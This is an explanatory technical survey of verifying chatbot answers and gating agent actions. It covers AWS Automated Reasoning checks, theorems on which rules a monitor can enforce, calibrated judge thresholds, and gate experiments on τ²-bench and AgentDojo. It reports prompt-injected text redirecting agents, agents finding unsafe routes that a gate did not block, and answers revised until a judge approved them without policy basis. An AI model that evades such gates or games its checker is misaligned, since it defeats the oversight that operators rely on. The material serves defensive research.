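An and colleagues adapted an existing set of questions about British government policies to measure how often ARc gets the verdict right. The set, *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), contains questions that people in the UK wrote about matters such as benefits and visas. Other workers read the full policy pages and wrote the answers, with any conditions. For example, a woman whose husband has died asks whether she can get a payment towards the funeral. The answer is yes, if she is arranging a funeral in the UK.

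An and colleagues turned some of these answers into wrong ones by a fixed procedure. Dropping the condition produces an answer that should be Satisfiable, and changing "yes" to "no" while keeping the condition produces one that should be Invalid. The resulting set has 563 items, with 377 correct answers and 186 wrong ones. They ran every item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, because language models do not always give the same output. ARc had generated all the rules from the policy pages, and nobody had reviewed them.

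The test measures only whether a method approves an answer, which for ARc means the verdict Valid. Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the method approves. An and colleagues also report what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. This report calls it "measured soundness".

The table compares ARc with several other methods. A language model acting as judge reads the policy and the answer and gives a verdict. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers that a model generates to the same question. Logic-LM and LINC, the two systems from 2023, translate the policy again for every question instead of storing the rules. The last two rows come from arithmetic alone, not from real systems.

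| Method | Measured soundness | Precision | Recall | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| ARc, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 14 |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 |
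| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 118 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 33 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 |
| Approving nothing | 100% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Approving everything | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% | 558 |

LINC has the highest measured soundness of the real systems, but it approved only 76 answers. It could not formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 1,149 for Logic-LM and 5 for ARc.

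Requiring three matching translations cut ARc's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut the correct ones from 317 to 169. With a single translation, ARc did about as well as three unanimous judges, so most of ARc's lead over the judges comes from requiring the translations to agree. The generated rules may also make a checker stricter, even without a solver. In a separate run, An and colleagues gave the three judges ARc's rules instead of the policy pages. The judges' wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, and their recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%.

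### What "99%" means

ARc's measured soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The 1,689 decisions include 1,510 in which ARc did not approve the answer, so it could not have made a wrong approval. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, about one in 18. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and one that approved everything would still score 67%, because only a third of the answers in the test were wrong.

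Logical soundness is a different property. A logically sound proof system never derives a false conclusion from true premises, so a single exception would disprove it. ARc can make ten wrong approvals and still use a logically sound solver, because the mistakes can arise before the solver starts. AWS says that the translation step may contain errors and that the solver's step is mathematically sound if the translation is correct. If the solver has no bugs and the test's labels are right, all ten wrong approvals came from faulty rules or translations.

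An and colleagues chose their metric, measured soundness, after talking to customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day. These operators want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, and measured soundness reflects that likelihood. Precision indicates how far to trust an answer that ARc has approved, which matters more to the person who receives the answer. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score well on measured soundness by approving nothing, so they also report recall.

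They accept the low recall because approving a wrong answer, such as one telling a customer that they qualify for an interest-free loan, can do real harm in a regulated industry. If ARc does not approve a correct answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a member of staff. In the test, this would have happened with almost nine answers in ten.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong approval is compared with holding back a correct answer. The judge with extended reasoning, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, approved 453 more correct answers than ARc and 39 more wrong ones, or about 12 correct ones for each wrong one. On this test, ARc is therefore the better of the two only if a wrong approval is more than about 12 times as harmful as holding back a correct answer. If it is more than 17 times as harmful, approving nothing would be better still, because ARc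 made only 17 correct approvals for each wrong one.

ARc approved 14.9% of the correct answers and 1.8% of the wrong ones, so a smaller share of its approvals would be wrong for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. At these rates, about one approval in 160 would be wrong for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and about one in nine for a chatbot that is right half the time. The rates are uncertain, because the ten wrong approvals over three runs could come from as few as four different items. An and colleagues caution that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots really make. Their version of the test set is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test on it.

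Amazon's advertising does not make these distinctions. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which announced the service's general release, does not define the figure in its title. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) claims "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". Only ARc's measured soundness reached 99%. On the ConditionalQA items, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

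### Revising the answers that ARc does not approve

In a test by An and colleagues, revising a chatbot's answers with ARc's feedback raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46% after three rounds. The chatbot answered questions about customer-facing policies from six businesses. ARc had generated rules from these policies, and people had reviewed the rules. Whenever ARc returned a verdict other than Valid, a language model used the feedback to revise the answer.

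Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the feedback includes a case in which the answer is false. In the park example, this case shows that the budget is enough with 15 credits. The model can then write that the visitor can enter if they buy 15 credits, which follows from the rules. Within five rounds, 68.8% of Satisfiable answers and 83.3% of Invalid ones became Valid, but only 24.6% of the answers with ambiguous translations and none of the Impossible ones did. An ambiguous translation often indicates a fault in the rule bank that rewriting the answer does not fix, such as two variables with overlapping meanings. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool that automatically revises the variables' descriptions to make ambiguous translations rarer.

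ARc itself decided which revised answers were Valid, so the 46% does not show how many were correct. An and colleagues used other judges in a similar experiment on the ConditionalQA items, with rules that nobody had reviewed. The share of answers that ARc found Valid rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. Measured against the verdicts of three model judges, ARc's soundness on the revised answers was 89.9%. This means that ARc approved about 10% of all the answers against the judges' verdicts, which is more than two fifths of those it approved. Many of these disputed answers may still have been correct, because the three judges are very strict and had recognized only about a third of the correct answers in the main test.

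Firmer evidence comes from 14 questions that human annotators had found the policy pages do not answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc approved an answer to one of them. When the three judges provided the feedback and verdicts instead, they approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14. Revising an answer until a judge approves it can evidently produce an answer that has no basis in the policy.

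### What a "Valid" verdict does not cover

A Valid verdict applies only to what the models have translated, and they can translate only what the bank has variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. Suppose the rules allow late homework with a doctor's note, and the bank has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine. The translation then records that the student has a note, but not that it is fake. The rules entail from this that the homework may be late, so the verdict may be Valid without any mistake by the solver.

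ARc records what it could not translate. According to AWS, it would probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise and add a NoTranslations finding, which developers should treat as a warning but can easily miss. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* includes sample code that reduces several findings to the most severe one. The code ranks NoTranslations as less severe than Valid, so the overall result for the homework claim would be Valid, and an application that uses only this result would approve the claim.

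ARc does not check whether the premises are true either. It takes them from the conversation, and some can come from the chatbot's own answer. In An and colleagues' example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", having at least $50 becomes the premise and being able to enter becomes the conclusion. If the chatbot invented the $50, the conclusion still follows, and the verdict can be Valid. The airline gate of Yu and colleagues avoids this problem by ignoring the agent's own assertions.

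### Acting on the verdict

ARc reports its findings but cannot stop a wrong answer by itself, so the company's application determines what happens next. AWS recommends withholding Invalid answers, asking the customer for more information when the translation is ambiguous, and setting a limit of two to five rounds of rewriting. If the answer is still not Valid after that, the application can send a standard message or show the best version with a warning. AWS Greenlight, a newer Amazon service, does block agents' tool calls that violate a policy, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

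Checking also delays the answer. ARc checks only complete answers, so the chatbot cannot show its text word by word if the text must be checked first. An and colleagues put the average delay at 5 to 15 seconds, mainly because of the three translations.

Finally, the application has to make sure that the check takes place. Two of the three ways of calling the service require developers to mark the text that ARc should examine. If they forget, the request succeeds without an error message, and the chatbot's answer goes out unchecked. According to AWS, the only sign is a usage count of zero in the response.

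## Which rules a gate on actions can enforce

Unlike ARc, a gate acts on its own verdict. It can use the history of completed actions, the details of the proposed action, and the values of the predicates in its rules, but it has no information about what the agent will do next. It cannot reverse a decision to allow an action, because the action's effect may be permanent.

To enforce a rule, a gate must stop every violation, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes an action in a run that obeys the rule from start to finish. Without this second requirement, a useless gate that blocks everything would qualify. For some rules, no gate can meet both requirements.

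### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that follows a program step by step, and halts it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule for which every violation is visible at a definite moment and cannot be undone by anything that follows. One example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and halts the program if it then tries to send a message.

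The proof assumes that the monitor has access only to the run so far, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares this run with other possible runs. For instance, whether a message leaks a secret can depend on whether the message would have been different if the secret had been different. Similarly, no gate can enforce exactly the rule that refunds must not depend on a customer's nationality, because a single refusal does not show how the agent would have treated a customer of another nationality. A gate can only enforce a stricter substitute, such as a ban on looking up nationality.

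A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that a later step might still satisfy, such as a guarantee that every customer who pays receives the service. The service may still come however long the customer has waited, so a violation is never certain. Schneider's monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that a seller who has taken a payment may take no action except to provide the service, but the seller can comply with that rule by taking no action.

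A gate cannot always enforce a deadline, even though a missed deadline can be detected. "Refunds must arrive within seven days" is a safety property, because the violation is certain once the seventh day has passed without a refund. But a gate can only block actions, and blocking actions does not stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit is counted in program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit runs out.

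### Holding an action back

Some monitors can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which can suppress an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and insert it later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment back and releasing it only when the confirmation arrives.

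Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a program can check and that permits doing nothing. They can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties, which belong to a class that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A renewal property permits an endless run exactly when it permits infinitely many of the run's beginnings. In a permitted run of payments and confirmations, there is always a later moment when no payment is outstanding, and the automaton can then release the actions it has held back.

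The rule is a renewal property if one confirmation covers all earlier payments, but not if each payment needs its own confirmation, because payments can overlap. Suppose the agent makes payments 1 and 2, confirms 1, makes payment 3, confirms 2, and continues in this way forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton can never safely release all the payments made so far. Ligatti and colleagues give the same sequence for a program that opens and closes resources.

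Holding an action back also requires that nobody outside needs it in the meantime. If a monitor reports an email as sent but holds it back, no reply will come. Agents often need the result of one action before they can choose the next.

### Three rules for an assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, therefore assumes that an action takes effect as soon as the gate allows it. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

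- **Spending cap:** transfers to any one recipient may not exceed a fixed total per day.
- **Revoked access:** once the user has revoked access, the assistant may not send anything.
- **Personal data:** the assistant may not email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.

The revocation rule has the same form as Schneider's ban on sending after reading, and the gate needs to store only whether the user has revoked access. For the spending cap, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If the cap is $500 and a recipient has already received $450 that day, the gate blocks a transfer of $100 and allows one of $50. A fixed number of states would not be enough, because the number of recipients is unlimited, but the gate has to store totals only for those who have received money. It also needs a trusted clock to determine the day.

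By Ray's first theorem, a deterministic gate can enforce a rule that permits at least one run if and only if the rule is a safety property and an automaton with the gate's kind of memory can recognize which histories still obey it. The theorem assumes that the values of the predicates are given and correct.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs this automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly the actions that would take the automaton into a violating state. No violation gets through, because a run can break a safety property only at a definite step, and the gate blocks that step. The gate is also transparent, because a run that obeys the rule never contains such a step.

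The other direction is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless run x breaks the rule, although each of its beginnings could still continue into a run that obeys it. Now let an agent propose the actions of x one by one. At every step, the same history and proposed action also occur in some run that obeys the rule. A transparent gate must allow the action in that run, and a deterministic gate must then allow it in x too, because the input is the same. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the rule.

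The condition on memory follows because a gate that enforces a rule allows every action in a history that obeys the rule and blocks the first action that breaks it. The gate is therefore an automaton that recognizes obedient histories. Ray also shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it can make random decisions or replace a proposed action with another.

A transparent gate cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it because the confirmation may still follow, and if none does, the money has already gone. A gate can enforce the reverse order, "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property, by keeping a record of which payments the customer has confirmed. Where the order cannot change, as with a service that follows payment, the guarantee has to come from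 something other than the gate.

### Finding out in advance whether a rule can block anything

Enforcing a rule can be easier than predicting its effects. Developers may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a set that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can determine this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

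Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. A developer could therefore write rules that carry out one instruction of a program at each action and report a violation when the program halts. No general method can determine whether a program halts, so none can determine whether such rules could ever block an action. The gate can still enforce these rules, because it only has to process one action at a time.

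The question can be answered if the counters can only grow and the rules compare them only with fixed limits. With a cap of $500, all totals above $500 are equivalent, so there are finitely many values to check. Checking one recipient is enough, because if any recipient's total can exceed the cap, it can also do so in a run with only that recipient. The spending cap, the revocation rule and a rule that users must log in before they see a record all meet these conditions.

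### When a predicate needs judgement

The ban on emailing personal data is a safety property too, and a gate could enforce it perfectly with an accurate record of which emails contain personal data. No database field records this, so a classifier or a language model has to give each email a score s, and the gate blocks the email if s reaches a threshold θ. The gate can then allow a violation (a miss) or stop a harmless action (a false block).

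Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. For each miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the lowest false-block rate that any method can achieve using the same information about each action.

Ray tests the theory on an artificial judge whose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for violations. For the gate to miss only 5% of violations, θ has to be about 0.86, which blocks 20% of harmless actions. Missing only 1% means blocking 43% of harmless actions. Long tasks make this tradeoff worse. If an agent attempts 20 independent violations and the gate misses each with a probability of 5%, at least one gets through 64% of the time. Reducing that 64% to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.25% per violation, at which this gate would block 62% of harmless actions.

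Giving a judge the context of a tool call can improve the trade-off. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and the other came from a tool's output, which did not. A judge that reads only the call cannot tell the two apart. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model separated them with a score of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a 3-billion-parameter model scored only 0.561.

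### A calibrated bound

Real judges do not come with known distributions, but developers can still bound the miss rate by calibration. They collect n known violations, have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerated miss rate of τ per action, they set θ to the score in position

k = ⌊(n + 1) · τ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If a new violation comes from the same source as the n examples, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 positions among them. The chance that it falls below θ is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is at most τ. To keep the risk for a whole task of H actions below δ, it is enough to set τ to δ/H.

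If k is zero, no threshold meets the target, and the gate must block everything. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 known violations. Keeping the total risk across a task of 20 actions to 5% requires at least 399. In one of Ray's tests, 23 judges scored short descriptions of 97 legitimate tasks and 35 forbidden ones, without any context. Calibration used half of the examples, which included too few violations for a 5% target, so every gate blocked everything. At a target of 10%, the gate that used the model Gemma 2 9B as its judge missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

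The gate blocked a much smaller share of harmless calls on an easier set of 60 complete tool calls. At the same 10% target, a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4% of the violations and blocked only 3% of the harmless calls. A gate that meets a calibrated bound may therefore block few harmless calls or very many, depending on how well its judge separates them from violations.

The bound assumes that future violations resemble the calibration examples, as if both came from one pool in random order. It can fail if the agent starts breaking the rule in new ways or someone manipulates what the judge reads. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a gate calibrated on one particular set may miss more than τ. The guarantees for the spending cap and the revocation rule need none of these assumptions, because they hold for every sequence of proposals.

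### Why logs of an unguarded agent can mislead

Before switching a gate on, a company might apply it to recorded runs and count the actions it would have blocked. This count can be misleading because a blocked agent does something else next, and the recordings do not include that step.

Ray proves the point with two imaginary agents that take two steps each. Each agent's first step is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every action the same score, so the scores provide no information. If the gate allows the first step, the second is always harmless, so recordings of the two agents without a gate look identical. The agents differ only after a block, when one proposes a harmless second step and the other proposes a new violation half the time.

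A gate that must never miss has to block both agents' first step. It can then allow the second step of the agent that has become harmless, but it has to block the other agent again. The expected number of false blocks is 0.5 for one agent and 1 for the other. No analysis of the original recordings can show the company which agent it has.

Ray also ran a small agent with and without a gate on the same 389 tasks from the benchmark AgentDojo, which contain outside text meant to redirect the agent. With a strict gate, the redirection failed in 34 tasks where it had succeeded without the gate, but succeeded in 5 where it had previously failed. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, since the setup was not perfectly repeatable. In a larger comparison with 949 runs per condition, the strict gate blocked 78% of all tool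 calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 25.4% to 18.0%.

If the predicates are exact, the guarantee holds however the agent reacts to a block, because it also covers whatever the agent proposes next. But the reaction does affect how many tasks the agent completes, so developers have to measure task completion with the gate switched on.

### Measured effects on customer-service agents

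Two teams have made such measurements on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate called FORGE, whose rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph that also shows which events may have influenced which others. Before each action, a program derives everything that follows from the rules and the recorded facts, and FORGE blocks the action if "deny" is among the results. With finitely many facts, this calculation always ends with a single answer. In the airline tests, the median decision took under a millisecond.

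*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) instead used four short hand-written programs. They check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change fits the allowance, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before changing it. In both projects, the agents also had the full policy in their prompts.

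| Test | Runs per condition | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, airline, three models | 600 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, retail, three models | 1,368 | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The same test with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues, eight retail tasks | 64 | 62.5% | 57.8% |

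Blocking actions helps an agent complete its airline tasks because the booking software does not check the policy. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. A block prevents the wrong change and, as in NOMOS, comes with an explanation. Reddy and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from the explanation and how much from the block. The retail software already rejects many forbidden commands, so a gate has less to do there. The drop on the eight retail tasks is within the range of chance, and a bug in one of the gates explains much of it.

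The gains came from the tasks in which a gate blocked an action. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. The success rate rose by 31.1 percentage points in these 33 and, on average, did not change in the rest. The benefit also depended on the model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done best without the gate, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

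Reddy and colleagues also checked each block against the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, because its rule was wrong, like the basic-economy rule in NOMOS. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. In one task, the customer gives a false account of the booking to obtain a cancellation. Agents without the gate were deceived in at least 15 of 16 runs. With the gate, which reads the booking from the database, they succeeded in all 16.

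Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the same 50 tasks they wrote them for, and they did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test, where the margin of error around the measured effect almost reaches zero. A correct block also does not ensure that the agent recovers. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed the task all five times.

Recovery is easier if the agent can satisfy the rule and try again. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a multi-agent system that assesses drug risks and must get a supervisor's approval before querying a government database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. After each block, the agent requested approval and repeated the query. All final answers were correct in both conditions, and the average run took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it.

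Enforcing rules about the flow of information reduces the number of tasks an agent completes by more, because a gate can enforce only a stricter substitute for them. Palumbo and colleagues compared two such substitutes on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as the agent. The first forbids every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The second checks whether the user asked for the action and where its details came from. Both reduced the share of runs in which outside text redirected the agent from 14.1% to below 1%. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 33.2% under the first and to 62.5% under the second.

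Dantas and colleagues review a study with a much worse result on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes that the gate did not block. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that the evidence comes from a single study. The gains with FORGE and the cancellation gate show that the verifier tax is avoidable, at least where the agent can find a permitted way to finish the task.

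## What consistency the rules provide

Calling a language model with a rule bank "consistent" can mean that the rules do not contradict each other, that an answer does not contradict the rules, that the answers do not contradict one another, or that the answers are true. Once the rules and answers are written in formal logic, a solver can test for all three kinds of contradiction, but answers that pass all three tests can still be false.

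### Consistent but false

An airline might have a single rule, that basic economy passengers cannot change flights. If somebody had typed "standard" instead of "basic economy", the rule bank would still be free of contradictions, but it would be wrong about both fares. The answer "Your flight leaves at noon" does not contradict the rule, even if the flight leaves at nine. A chatbot that tells every customer that changes are free never contradicts itself, but its answer is wrong for basic economy passengers.

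Suppose a customer has a basic economy ticket, and the chatbot writes, "You have a standard ticket, and you can change your flight." Both statements are false, but neither contradicts the other or the single rule, and the rule does not contradict itself.

Some researchers use "consistency" for a stronger property. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls an answer factually consistent only if an external knowledge base entails it. Such an answer can still be false if the knowledge base contains errors.

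### Why two approved answers can contradict each other

Suppose a checker approves every answer that does not contradict the rules. Let M be the rules and known facts, and let C be a claim they do not settle, so that M entails neither C nor NOT C.

- Since M does not entail NOT C, at least one case satisfies both M and C. The checker therefore approves C.
- Since M does not entail C, at least one case satisfies both M and NOT C. The checker therefore approves NOT C as well.

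The checker tests each answer separately, so two answers can both pass even when no single case satisfies both. For example, if nobody has looked up the fare, a customer can be told on Monday that she may change her flight and on Tuesday that she may not. Both answers would still pass with a better solver.

Language models do give contradictory answers. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a test in which Llama 2 70B, an older model, answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and again when asked whether it is not one. A rule bank that does not mention albatrosses would block neither answer.

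### Requiring entailment

One remedy is to approve an answer only if the rules entail it. If at least one case satisfies all the rules, approved answers cannot contradict each other, because all of them are true in any such case.

If the answers also depend on what a customer has said, they are all true in any case that satisfies the rules and all the customer's statements. They can contradict each other only if no case satisfies the rules and all those statements. For example, a customer who calls her ticket "standard" in one chat and "basic economy" in the next may get opposite answers, each of which follows from what she said at the time.

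However, the checker holds back every answer that the rules do not settle, including correct ones. This is one reason ARc approved so few of the correct answers in its main test. Faulty translations also contributed, and the test does not separate the two effects.

The deduction itself is much more reliable. *TANSAR* (2026) tested a solver that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" without using a language model. The solver matched the reference answer on all 600 questions from ProofWriter, a set of artificial reasoning problems. On FOLIO, which uses richer logic, it matched 187 of the 199 problems whose formulas it could read.

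### Keeping earlier answers as premises

The other remedy is to let an unsettled answer pass but store it as a new premise. The checker accepts a later answer only if there is some case in which that answer, the rules and everything stored so far all hold, so the accepted answers cannot contradict one another. If the chatbot says on Monday that the customer may change her flight, the checker blocks an answer on Tuesday that she may not.

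If Monday's answer had been "no", the checker would have blocked Tuesday's "yes" instead. Whichever answer the model gives first therefore settles a question that the airline never decided. If somebody later finds that the fare is basic economy, the stored "yes" contradicts the rules and must be removed.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built an early system that can revise any stored answer. A small language model answers yes-or-no questions about animals and plants, and the system stores each answer with the model's confidence in it. It also has weighted constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A solver then chooses a truth value for every statement so as to minimize

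λ · (total confidence of the answers it flips) + (total weight of the constraints it breaks)

where λ sets how much the model's own answers count. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem. For example, the model believed that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which a constraint forbids. Giving up "plant" would have broken further constraints, because the model also believed that a pine is a tree, so the solver gave up "vertebrate".

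The data set contained 2,612 constraints and 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. With the solver, the answers satisfied 96.0% of applicable constraints, up from 72.5%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. When the system also gave the model related earlier answers before each question, the figures reached 97.0% and 86.6.

Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the test itself, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the same constraints that the solver enforces. The solver could also introduce errors. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak constraints linked these traits to cats and together outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat", which made the collection more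 consistent but less accurate.

Later researchers tried to avoid hand-written constraints. In ConCoRD (2022), a second model estimates which pairs of candidate answers contradict each other, and a MaxSAT solver picks the best combination. LoCo-LMs (2025) instead trains the language model itself to respect given constraints.

Checking claims only in pairs can miss contradictions. Suppose a plane has two cabins, and a chatbot says that Ana and Ben sit in different cabins, that Ben and Carla do, and that Ana and Carla do. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such sets exist at ever larger sizes. The paper's system, QXR, uses a language model to judge whether whole groups of claims are consistent, narrows each conflict to a minimal group, and deletes a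 small number of claims so that every such group loses at least one. Finding the smallest deletion is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Because a language model judges the groups, QXR cannot prove that the remaining claims are consistent.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, use a solver for this judgement. Their benchmark has 390 case files, each with sets of about five related questions. The model must say whether the file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it unknown. After each answer, the system translates it into a formula and adds it to the formulas for the case file and the earlier answers. If no case satisfies them all, the solver returns a group of answers that clash, and the model revises its latest answer or, if that fails, an earlier one. These are the results for the model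 DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Correct answers | Sets without contradiction | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Voting gave slightly more correct answers than repair but left contradictions in over a third of the sets. In a lighter version of the test, 97% of DeepSeek-R1's repaired sets had no contradictions, but 29% of the individual answers were wrong.

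Even with perfect translations, a wrong answer can pass the check in two ways. The model can give a definite answer about a statement that the file leaves open, or it can answer "unknown" when the file determines the answer. "Unknown" adds no formula, so a model that always gave this answer would never contradict itself. The share of "unknown" answers barely changed in these tests, so it does not explain the improvement. In a manual check, 91% to 95% of the translations were correct, depending on the type of problem.

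A store of earlier answers also has to drop those that no longer hold. *PACMI* (2026) traces the classic method to "truth maintenance" systems of 1979 and 1986, which record the reason for each belief and withdraw the belief when that reason no longer applies. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to conversations. A language model identifies the claims in each message and what they depend on, and a program stores these links. If "you can change your flight" depends on "your ticket is standard", withdrawing the claim about the ticket also flags the claim about the change.

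A proof shows that the program flags exactly the claims with a recorded link, direct or indirect, to the withdrawn one, and that no two remaining claims have a recorded conflict. The proof does not cover links or conflicts that the language model failed to record. In one test, models answered questions about a long list in which later entries replaced 35% to 40% of the facts. The system raised five models' accuracy on simple questions from 46–95% to 94–98%. For this result, it received the updates in structured form rather than extracting them from text.

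An expired claim is harder to detect when nobody says it has changed. *NeuSymMS* (2026) uses a rule that replaces an old fact when a new one gives a different value for the same property, such as a new employer. But when a customer mentions that she has moved abroad, her stored home airport may also be out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and memory systems on such implicit conflicts, and the best model was only 55.2% accurate.

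### When the rules collide

Both remedies need rules that can all be true together. In the airline refund policy that An and colleagues studied, a general sentence near the beginning denies a refund to anyone who did not travel although the flight operated. A later passage lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline denied boarding. ARc turned these passages into two separate rules:

flight operated AND NOT travelled → NOT eligible for a refund

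denied boarding → eligible for a refund

A customer then writes that the flight operated but he did not travel because he was denied boarding, and the chatbot replies that he is eligible. The first rule makes him ineligible and the second makes him eligible, so the two rules and his statement cannot all be true.

Any claim follows from such a contradiction. If he is eligible, then he is eligible *or* the airline owes him a million dollars. But he is also not eligible, so the airline owes him a million dollars. A checker that tested only for entailment would approve any claim, but ARc checks for a contradiction first, so it returned the verdict Impossible and the two rules.

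Both rules hold for every passenger who boards and travels, so testing the rule bank as a whole would not have revealed the fault. The bank is consistent, but it implies that no passenger like this customer exists.

The English policy doesn't have this problem because readers understand that the exception limits the general sentence. Adding "AND NOT denied boarding" to the first rule would express that limit. Deleting either rule would also remove the contradiction. So would a convention that refusals always win, but the airline would then wrongly refuse this refund. A solver can find the conflicting rules but not the right repair. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) therefore gives a language model a minimal set of conflicting rules and the original text, and asks it to revise the formal version.

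### What a program can prove about the rules alone

A solver can find several kinds of fault in the rules before any customer asks a question. To test for each kind, it looks for a case that satisfies certain formulas. If no such case exists, the rules have that fault.

| Fault | No case satisfies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole bank is contradictory | All the rules | "Every ticket is refundable" and "No ticket is refundable", in a bank that requires at least one ticket |
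| Rules collide in a particular situation | The rules and a description of the situation | A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated |
| A rule is redundant | The other rules and the denial of this one | "Full-time staff with over 24 months are eligible", beside the same rule for 12 months |
| A rule never applies | The rules and this rule's condition | A rule for tickets that are both basic economy and business class |

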